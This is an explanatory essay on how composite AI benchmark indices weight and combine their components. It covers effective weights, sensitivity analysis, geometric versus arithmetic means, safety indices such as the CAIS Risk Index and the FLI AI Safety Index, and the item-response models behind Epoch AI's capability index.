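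Paruolo and colleagues explain the problem through a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a third of the weight for each. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for one ninth each. The dean could give all three the same spread by using standard scores, but that may not be enough. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, they reinforce each other, and each ends up with nearly three times the influence of publications. (The measure here is the squared correlation with the total.)

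They found similar gaps in published rankings. The 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking gave the ratio of teachers to students a weight of 20%, but it had only about 9% of the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence, because countries that did well on one component usually did well on all of them. The paper calls the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic".

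Makers can't always correct this by adjusting the weights. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component the importance the makers had declared. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, so doing better on that component would lower the score. *Purely analytic composites* (2026), which traces attempts to solve the problem back to 1938, offers an algebraic method that makes influence match the intended weights. The method would make an index harder to explain, though, and a plain average appeals to people partly because they can check it by hand.

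### Effective weights in real AI results

Results in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 show how far nominal and effective weights can differ. Four models have complete results on two tests each in cyber, software engineering and science, and three in mathematics. The table averages the tests within each domain and gives each domain a quarter of the total. This is only an illustration, because CAISI infers its overall scores instead of averaging domains.

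| Domain (nominal weight 25%) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Most it can move the average | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 30.4 | 43.3 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 7.8 points | 50% |
| Software engineering | 58.5 | 73.9 | 79.5 | 84.9 | 6.6 points | 41% |
| Science | 83.0 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 1.3 points | 8% |
| Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 0.4 points | 1% |
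| Plain average | 67.3 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 82.9 | | |

The models' mathematics averages span less than 2 points, while their cyber averages span about 31. Each of the four domains has a weight of 25%, so mathematics can separate two of these models by about 0.4 points on the index, and cyber by almost 8. Despite the equal weights, cyber and software engineering account for about 91% of the variation. These figures would change with a different group of models. Mathematics would have much more influence among models that still struggled with school mathematics competitions.

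An obvious remedy is min-max scaling, which gives the weakest of the four models 0 in each domain and the strongest 100. This moves GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview, with an average of 86.8 against 85.5, even though Mythos Preview leads in three of the four domains. The order changes because scaling turns GPT-5.5's one-point lead in mathematics into a 58-point lead. CAISI's standard errors on the mathematics tests are as high as 3.5 points, so the original one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

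The plain average gives the better answer here. If four models are about equally good at mathematics, their mathematics scores should have little effect on the ranking, so the low effective weight doesn't need correcting. But it would be wrong to tell readers that mathematics decides a quarter of the ranking.

### Testing a ranking against other weights

Since several sets of weights are usually defensible, it makes sense to try many of them. Statisticians call this uncertainty analysis, and over weights it works as follows:

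1. Decide which weights count as plausible, for example anything within 5 percentage points of the published ones.
2. Draw thousands of sets of weights at random from that range.
3. Recompute every model's score and rank for each set.
4. Report each model's range of ranks, or how often it came first, second and so on.

One established version is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains. The method can also find what kind of weights would put a given model first. In the plain average of CAISI's results, mathematics would need about 80% of the weight to put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview, with the other three domains sharing the rest equally. Hardly anyone would defend that weighting, so plausible reweighting would not reverse the order of the two models, though min-max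 scaling could.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) is the most thorough analysis of this kind for AI models. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tests and 4,576 models. When every possible combination of weights was equally likely, a model other than the official leader came first in 38% of draws, and 23 models came first at least once. The official leader ranked 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics test.

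The 38% probably overstates the problem, because the draws included weightings that no one would reasonably choose, such as putting nearly all the weight on one test. The leader changed in 12% of draws when Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, in 19% when they let the weights vary more, and in 63% when the weights were very uneven. The leaderboard also contained thousands of models, many of them variants of one another, so some of the changes at the top may have been between nearly identical models. Still, even a 12% chance of a different leader is a good reason not to make much of first place.

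A sensitivity analysis that varies the weights only slightly can make a ranking look sturdier than it is. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which ranks industries, varied each weight by at most 5 percentage points. Across 10,000 draws, five industries shifted by an average of 0.19 places. This is reassuring about disagreements of a few points, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change if one component's weight were doubled.

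Several smaller AI leaderboards have tried a few alternative weightings. *StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online store, normally gives 70% of the score to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Raising reliability to 40% and cutting business results to 50% changed only the fifth and sixth places among seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol had trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.538 to 0.552 but moved ahead by 0.619 to 0.608. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found the same top four models under every composite rule it tried, but concluded that the order of the top three was an artefact of the weights.

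*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranked 37 language models on how well they imitate survey respondents. Equal weights produced almost the same ranking as the default weights, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but counting only two of the components lowered the correlation to 0.50. Setting a test's weight to zero removes it from the index, which usually changes a ranking more than adjusting the weights of the remaining tests. Sha and Zhao likewise concluded that the choice of tests affected their ranking more than the choice of weights.

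Country rankings often behave similarly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compared 47 alternative rankings and found that countries at the top and bottom moved little. It publishes a median rank and an interval for each country, so readers can see which positions are stable.

### When weights matter less

Makers of AI indices can fairly answer complaints about their weights by pointing out that most reasonable weightings rank models in a similar order, because results on different ability tests correlate strongly. If one model beats another on every component, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. For example, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in all four domains of CAISI's results, so reweighting the domains can't put Opus 4.8 ahead.

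The defence works better for models of very different strength than for close rivals, because a correlation across thousands of models mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong ones and may not hold among models of similar ability. Sha and Zhao measured how closely the tests agreed, using a statistic that equals 1 when all the tests vary together and rises as they diverge. On that leaderboard it was about 1.4 for fairly strong models and about 2.5 for the strongest, possibly because the strongest models' developers had trained them with different priorities. The tests therefore agreed less at the top of the ranking, where readers care most about the order.

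The defence also applies only to components that correlate. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no total formed with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For two nearly identical tests, with ρ at 0.96, that limit is 0.99, and the weights hardly matter. For two unrelated tests, the limit is 0.71, which equal weights achieve when both tests have the same spread. If a test of refusing harmful requests turned out to be unrelated to ability, an index that weighted the two equally would track neither very closely, and shifting weight towards one would make the index a worse guide to the other.

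## How an average lets a strength offset a weakness

In a weighted average, the gain on one component needed to offset a one-point loss on another depends only on the ratio of their weights, however badly a model does on either. A model that falls from 95 to 94 on a component needs the same gain elsewhere to keep its average as one that falls from 6 to 5. Compensability is the degree to which a high result on one component can make up for a low result on another, and the OECD handbook describes a weighted average as fully compensatory.

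A gain can fully offset a loss when both are money. A shop that loses £1 on milk and makes an extra £1 on bread breaks even, however badly milk was already selling. But a weighted sum also assumes that its components don't interact, and the handbook gives a counterexample: several acidifying pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. An AI agent's skill and its resistance to hijacking probably interact too, because an attacker can do more with a hijacked agent if it is skilled.

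### Two agents under different formulas

Suppose agent X scores 90 on task success and 20 on resistance to hijacking, and agent Y scores 55 on both. The arithmetic mean is 55 for each, so an index that averaged the two tests would show a tie.

The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. X gets √(90 × 20), or about 42, and Y still gets 55. The minimum counts only the lower score, so X gets 20 and Y gets 55.

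All three belong to one family, which Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, uses to compare versions of a United Nations index. For two equally weighted scores it can be written as

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Y's two scores are equal, so it scores 55 whatever p is. The choice of p therefore only determines how much uneven scores lower an agent's result.

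| Formula | p | Agent X (90, 20) | Agent Y (55, 55) | Task-success points that one point of hijacking resistance is worth to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | approaches 0 | 42.4 | 55 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 32.7 | 55 | about 20 |
| Minimum | approaches −∞ | 20 | 55 | no number is enough |

The geometric mean limits how much a strength can offset a weakness. X can still raise its score by completing more tasks, but a perfect 100 on task success would only bring it to 44.7. Even with perfect task success, an agent would need a hijacking resistance of about 30 to match Y.

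The formula also affects which improvements raise the score most. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures, so both have the same arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, one more point on a weak measure raises the first country's score by 19%, while one more point on any measure raises the second's by only 4%. A developer who wanted a higher score on a geometric index would have a similar reason to work on its model's worst results.

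Still, none of these formulas captures how skill and hijacking interact. If X's task success rose from 90 to 100, its geometric mean would go up, even though anyone who hijacked it would control a more capable agent.

### Counting wins instead of adding points

A chapter of the handbook based on material by Giuseppe Munda also describes a method that never lets points gained on one component offset points lost on another. For every pair of models, the index maker calculates the support for ranking the first above the second by adding the weights of the components on which the first does better, plus half the weight of any component on which they tie. The maker then lists every possible ranking of the models, adds up the pairwise support for each, and keeps the ranking with the most support.

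In this method a weight does express importance, because it works like a number of votes. The components also don't need a common scale, so nobody has to choose constants to convert an Elo rating into a percentage.

But X and Y tie here too, with one win each. If a third test of equal weight gave X 61 and Y 60, X would win two of the three and rank first, even if its hijacking resistance fell to zero. The method ignores how large the differences are, which the handbook lists as a drawback. The handbook also calls the method "non-compensatory", which could mislead anyone worried about a severe weakness, because small leads on two other tests can still outweigh that weakness, even though one large lead can't.

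The method can also fail to produce a clear order. Model A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. In the handbook's example with five countries, three different orders tied for first place. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of countries, because ten countries have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The choice of formula matters more when the results are more uneven. In the handbook's ranking of 23 countries by technological achievement, South Korea came fifth under the weighted sum, ninth under pairwise majority and 16th under the geometric mean. Its figures for royalties and internet use were very low, and its strength in patents could offset them only in the weighted sum.

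AI models' results on ability tests are usually less lopsided. The geometric means of the four domain scores in CAISI's comparison are 61.6 for GLM-5.2, 71.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.5 for GPT-5.5 and 81.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The models rank in the same order under the arithmetic mean, though the gap between top and bottom is about 16 points instead of 20. The arithmetic mean is therefore a reasonable choice for an index of general ability. The formula matters much more if an index also includes something that doesn't rise with ability, which may be true of hijacking resistance.

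### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compiles the Human Development Index from life expectancy, schooling and income. It used an arithmetic mean until 2010, when it changed to a geometric mean. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) explains that a low achievement in one dimension is no longer "linearly compensated for" by a higher one in another. UNDP still uses this formula in its *Technical Notes* (2025).

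The change started an argument about how much a gain in one component should offset a loss in another. Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's development research group, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy in the index. His 2011 paper *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* put the figure at $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's score. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

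This result follows from the feature that makes a geometric mean attractive, which is that it gives the most credit for improving whatever is lowest. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, that was income, so a few extra cents counted for a great deal and gains in life expectancy counted for little by comparison.

The same thing could happen with AI. A weak model might score 2 on coding and 40 on hijacking resistance. If an update raised its coding score to 3 and cut its resistance to 27, its geometric mean would rise slightly, because 3 × 27 is more than 2 × 40. A one-point change affects a geometric mean most when it is in the lowest score, which won't always be the safety score.

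Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, so its exchange rates don't measure the value of a life. He also pointed out that the change had little effect on scores. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

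Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that if exchange rates don't matter, Rodríguez had no reason to object to the constant ones in the old formula. This seems right, because deciding how far one component can replace another means deciding on exchange rates. Ravallion agreed that the old formula had been dubious, but preferred an alternative, the Chakravarty index, which also limits compensation. However, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings.

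Fleurbaey offers a better defence than Rodríguez did. He was answering the economist Sudhir Anand, who objected that a year of life should count equally for rich and poor. (Anand describes the two formulas in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, 2018.) Fleurbaey replies that anyone would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones, so the year adds more to a country's score when income and schooling are high. Whom to help first is a separate question, and the answer can still be the poorest country. He thinks the confusion arises because UNDP publishes the scores without saying how much priority low-scoring countries should get.

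Fleurbaey also identifies a problem with the geometric mean that would be worse for AI. A zero on any component makes the whole score zero, so he argues that zero should mark a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. UNDP sets its zero for life expectancy at 20 years, which it can justify because a society whose members died younger than that would struggle to reproduce itself. But a zero on an AI test often just means the test was hard. If the Intelligence Index were a geometric mean, a model that solved none of the 40 physics problems in CritPt would score zero overall, however good it was at everything else.

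The choice of zero would affect rankings even without such extreme results. For example, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's AA-Briefcase Elo rating before dividing it. In an arithmetic mean, subtracting 400 instead would add the same amount to almost every model's total and not change the order. In a geometric mean, it would double the component score of a model rated 600 and barely change that of a model rated 2,000. Switching to a geometric mean would therefore make the order depend on one arbitrary constant, the number subtracted, instead of another, the divisor.

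### Tests that give zero for a violation

Some AI tests stop strengths from offsetting weaknesses more directly, by giving a model no credit for a task if it does one unacceptable thing. In AutomationBench-AA, the test of office workflows, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail. In FrontierCode, a code change that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, even if it does well on everything else. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a material hallucination (an invented claim that matters to the work) reduces the task's score to zero.

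These rules make sense. A lawyer can't use a brief that rests on an invented fact, so good style shouldn't earn it partial credit. But the rules penalize a minor violation as much as a disastrous one.

The protection also applies only within a task, so high completion on some tasks can offset violations on others. Suppose agent P completes 90% of the objectives in every office task but breaks a guardrail in one task out of five. Its average is 0.8 × 90, or 72. Agent Q never breaks a guardrail and completes 72% of the objectives in every task, so it also averages 72. On the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA, P would break a guardrail in about 131 tasks and Q in none.

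Averaging the test into the index makes a weakness even easier to offset. P's violations lower its AutomationBench-AA score by 18 points, but that test has a weight of 5%, so they reduce its Intelligence Index score by only 0.9 points. P could recover those with a gain of 6 points on AA-Briefcase, equal to 120 Elo points. Even if P broke a guardrail in every task, it would lose only 4.5 index points, less than the eight-point variation in Fable 5.1's score across effort settings. Harvey LAB-AA is not part of the index, so invented claims in that test do not affect the total.

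An index maker could prevent this by applying the rule to the total, for example by withholding the score of any model that breaks guardrails in more than 5% of tasks. A model at 5.1% would then lose its score while one at 4.9% kept it, even though they differ by about one task on a test of this size. The maker would have to defend the threshold, but readers could see it and argue about it.

### Safety scores that are averages too

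A safety index reported beside the capability index can also hide a weakness behind a strength, because it too is a single number.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index for AI models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the index averages six tests:

- whether a model answers questions about virology that could help with both medicine and weapons
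- how easily jailbreaks defeat an agent's safeguards
- how overconfident the model is on difficult academic questions
- whether pressure makes it give answers it knows are false
- whether it deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios
- whether it takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games

When the index launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. A model could get that score with 33.6 on every test, or with 100, the worst possible result, on virology and about 20 on each of the others. A model that became 12 points worse at refusing dangerous virology questions could make up for it by becoming 12 points less overconfident about exam questions, a trade hardly anyone would accept if asked directly.

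The average is still useful because it covers several kinds of behaviour that a capability index omits, and because a model with a low score on it can't do badly on all of them. How models' rankings on the Risk Index compare with their ability is a separate question that depends on the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

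| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
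| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers how well a company is prepared for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Anthropic received a D+ in this area, but an F would have lowered its overall score by only about 0.2, to roughly 2.4, and it would still have come first. A reader who sees only the overall C+ could easily miss that one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing such risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

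If each company were graded on its worst domain instead, the top three would get a D or D+ and the other six would all get an F. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, although Meta has a published safety framework and Mistral doesn't. The average is more informative for someone who wants to know which companies are making some effort.

The grades also depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. A different panel might have given different grades, but any overall average would still let a high grade in one domain offset a low grade in another.

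One source the reviewers saw was HELM Safety, a group of five tests from Stanford University. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.80 out of 1, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 averaged 0.81.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Safe responses to plainly harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 0.49 | 1.00 |
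| AnthropicRedTeam | Resistance to hostile probing | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | Balancing helpfulness with harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.46 |

A better averaging formula wouldn't separate these two models. Their geometric means are both 0.78, and their worst results are 0.49 and 0.46. Their scores are about equally uneven, but they are weak in different areas. A company that wanted to screen job applicants with one of them should worry about DeepSeek's result on bias, which only the separate scores show.

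### When the worst result should decide

Averaging risks is defensible when the harms are similar and add up. If an agent processes invoices and each mistake costs about the same to fix, its owner can use the average error rate to estimate the cost of mistakes over a year, because good weeks offset bad ones.

Averaging also makes sense when several tests are noisy measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. Taking the minimum instead tends to select a score that error has pushed down. If a model's true score is 50 on each of six tests and the standard error is 5 points, the lowest of the six results will be about 44 on average. Adding more tests would lower it further, so a model could look worse just because evaluators had tested it more.

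The worst result matters more when an attacker can choose which route to use. Suppose an agent blocks 99% of attacks through each of five routes, such as emails and web pages, but only 50% through a sixth. Its average is about 91%. An attacker who knows about the sixth route will use it and succeed half the time, so the average greatly overstates the agent's security. But evaluators need enough trials on each route to be confident that the weak one is in fact weak.

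Irreversible harm is another reason to look at the worst result, since later good performance can't undo it. The worst result also matters for dangerous capabilities, where it is the highest score. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, averaging that score with a low score for hacking would understate the danger.

The argument also applies to the market as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. A person looking for help with an attack can try several models and use whichever one agrees, so strong safeguards on the others provide little protection. A poorly protected model adds little risk if it isn't capable enough to help the attacker, so identifying the weakest model that matters requires information about both safeguards and ability.

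## Indices that infer one underlying ability from many tests

Epoch AI infers each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the pattern of its test results, without a table of weights. CAISI does something similar. This solves the problem of comparing models that were run on different tests, but the arguments about weights and about strengths offsetting weaknesses still apply.

### Comparing students who sat different exams

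Suppose Ana scored 80% on an easy exam and Ben scored 60% on a hard one. Their marks alone don't show who is better. But if other students took both exams and typically scored 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, those results show how much harder the second exam is, so we can put Ana and Ben on one scale.

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, does this with a formula. In its simplest form, each student has an ability θ, each question (or "item") has a difficulty δ, and

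probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

If we treat each exam as a set of equally hard questions, the students who sat both were 2.2 units above the easy exam and level with the hard one, so the hard exam is 2.2 units harder. Ana is 1.4 units above the easy exam. Ben is 0.4 units above the hard one, so he is 2.6 units above the easy one. Ben is therefore ahead of Ana, and the formula predicts that he would have scored about 93% on her exam.

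This assumes that the results on both exams depend on a single ability. If one exam tested French and the other chemistry, the same calculation would still be possible, but its result would mean very little.

CAISI uses this simple version, with AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions. It says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The fit in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

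That report also shows why inference is useful when results are missing. GPT-5.4 mini has no result on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were hard for every model. If each model were scored by its average across the domains it took, GPT-5.4 mini would rank above DeepSeek, 65.3% to 63.1%, only because its average leaves out a hard test. On the four domains both models took, DeepSeek leads 67.3% to 65.3%. CAISI's inferred scores also put DeepSeek ahead, 800 to 749.

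### The formula behind ECI

Epoch AI works with whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks, and adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the capability of model m, which is the number Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. A model with a capability equal to D_b should score 50%.
- a_b is the slope of benchmark b, which sets how quickly expected scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

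Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

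A steep benchmark separates models well, but only near its own difficulty. IRT shows this with the item information curve, which a comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* describes as a graph of how precisely an item measures a trait at each level of that trait. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model at ECI 145. At ECI 165, ARC-AGI gives less information than WeirdML because a model's expected score on it is already 98%.

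The data can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no uncertainty interval only because Epoch AI defined their scores. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

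Epoch AI gets the intervals from a Bayesian fit, which produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best set. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The sets also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. If it is ahead in 2,880 of 4,000 sets, that probability is 72%.

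That probability depends on the formula being right. The interval covers uncertainty about where a model sits on the scale, but not about whether one scale is enough. The probability also depends on smaller choices, such as the rule for perfect scores, which Epoch AI lowers to 99.9%. A score of 99.9% is odds of 999 to 1, while 99% is 99 to 1, which probably explains why Tim H found the index sensitive to the cut-off.

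### An inferred score still has weights

In CAISI's version, the weights are easy to find. Let x_j be 1 if a model solved task j and 0 if it didn't, and let w_j be the weight of that task. The best-fitting ability θ is the one at which

sum of w_j x_j = sum of w_j p_j(θ)

Here p_j(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ solves task j. The left side is the weighted total of tasks that the model solved, and the right side is the weighted total that a model of ability θ should solve. (The equation comes from setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero.)

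The right side always rises with θ, so two models that took the same tasks and have the same weighted total get exactly the same score, whichever tasks they solved. One could be good at hacking and poor at mathematics, and the other the reverse. With complete data, this kind of inference therefore ranks models in the same order as a weighted average and is just as compensatory.

Someone also has to choose the weights. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. For the three models with complete results in the DeepSeek report, the plain average across domains is 63.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (inferred score 800), 70.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 (999) and 83.1% for GPT-5.5 (1260).

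When the data are individual right and wrong answers, the ability estimate depends on the sum of a_j x_j, where a_j is the slope of question j and x_j is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a steeper question counts for more. This applies only approximately to ECI, which uses benchmark scores and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A benchmark's weight in ECI is roughly its slope divided by the square of its noise.

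If WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally noisy, one point on ARC-AGI counts as much as 2.6 points on WeirdML. Suppose model P scores 46% on WeirdML and 77% on ARC-AGI, while model Q scores 72% and 67%. An ECI computed from these two tests alone would be about 150 for both models, despite their 26-point gap on WeirdML.

Abstract puzzles count 2.6 times as much as machine learning because of the data, not because Epoch AI chose that ratio. Epoch AI describes the method as giving more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal", where "signal" means agreement with whatever the tests have in common. Suppose Epoch AI added a test of refusing harmful requests, and the results were unrelated to ability. The best-fitting curve for that test would be almost flat, the fit would treat the variation in its results as noise, and the ECI scores would barely move. This is the right behaviour for an index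 of general ability, but it means that adding a few safety tests could not turn ECI into a safety index.

The choice of tests also acts as a weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They accepted this because results on individual questions are often unavailable. CAISI has those results, but it weights benchmarks equally within each domain, so it has the same flaw there, although the domain would still count for a fifth.

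### How much one dimension explains

A single inferred number fits AI models' results fairly well, which it would not do if the models had many unrelated abilities. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, which Epoch AI gives as one reason for having an index. For pairs in the same category, the median is only slightly higher, at 0.79. The correlation between ECI and individual benchmarks has a median of 0.90 and ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, though this is partly circular because each of those benchmarks goes into ECI.

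Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of test results that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability.

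Epoch AI then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise. The second component had these main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
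| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and some mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

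The remaining differences could be real even though they are consistent with noise. Principal component analysis finds patterns that several tests share, so real differences in a skill that only one test measures look much like noise. Epoch AI also had to fill many gaps in the data with estimates from similar cases, which could make the results look tidier than they are.

Other researchers have found an even larger first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to results for 156 models from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks were strongly related to it. The paper interprets this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

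Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the first component over time. Tests agree partly because later models are better at everything, so he also removed the release-date trend.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
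| Krakauer, after removing the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, models from September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The drop from 90% to 77% is perhaps the best evidence for a general factor, because most of the agreement remains after controlling for time. The later drop to 64% might mean that models have become more specialised since reasoning models arrived, but it is based on four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm it statistically.

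Krakauer also subtracted the first component and examined the remaining scores. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But most of that average results from the subtraction itself. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so the correlations have to average about −0.25 even if no model is specialised.

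Two tests of difficult reasoning, MATH and GPQA Diamond, still rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.59). So did GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and HumanEval, a test of short programs (0.53). GSM8K and GPQA Diamond moved in opposite directions (−0.80). With only 19 models, this pattern is suggestive at best.

The dominant factor may also largely reflect model size rather than intelligence. Kearns (2025) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, based on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. When he modelled size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and his capability estimates predicted results on new tests better than those from an existing method that applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. The finding may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which probably vary less in size than the models on an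 open leaderboard.

### One ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

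Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every skill improved together. But it isn't conclusive, because training on this data might also improve other skills. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data included.

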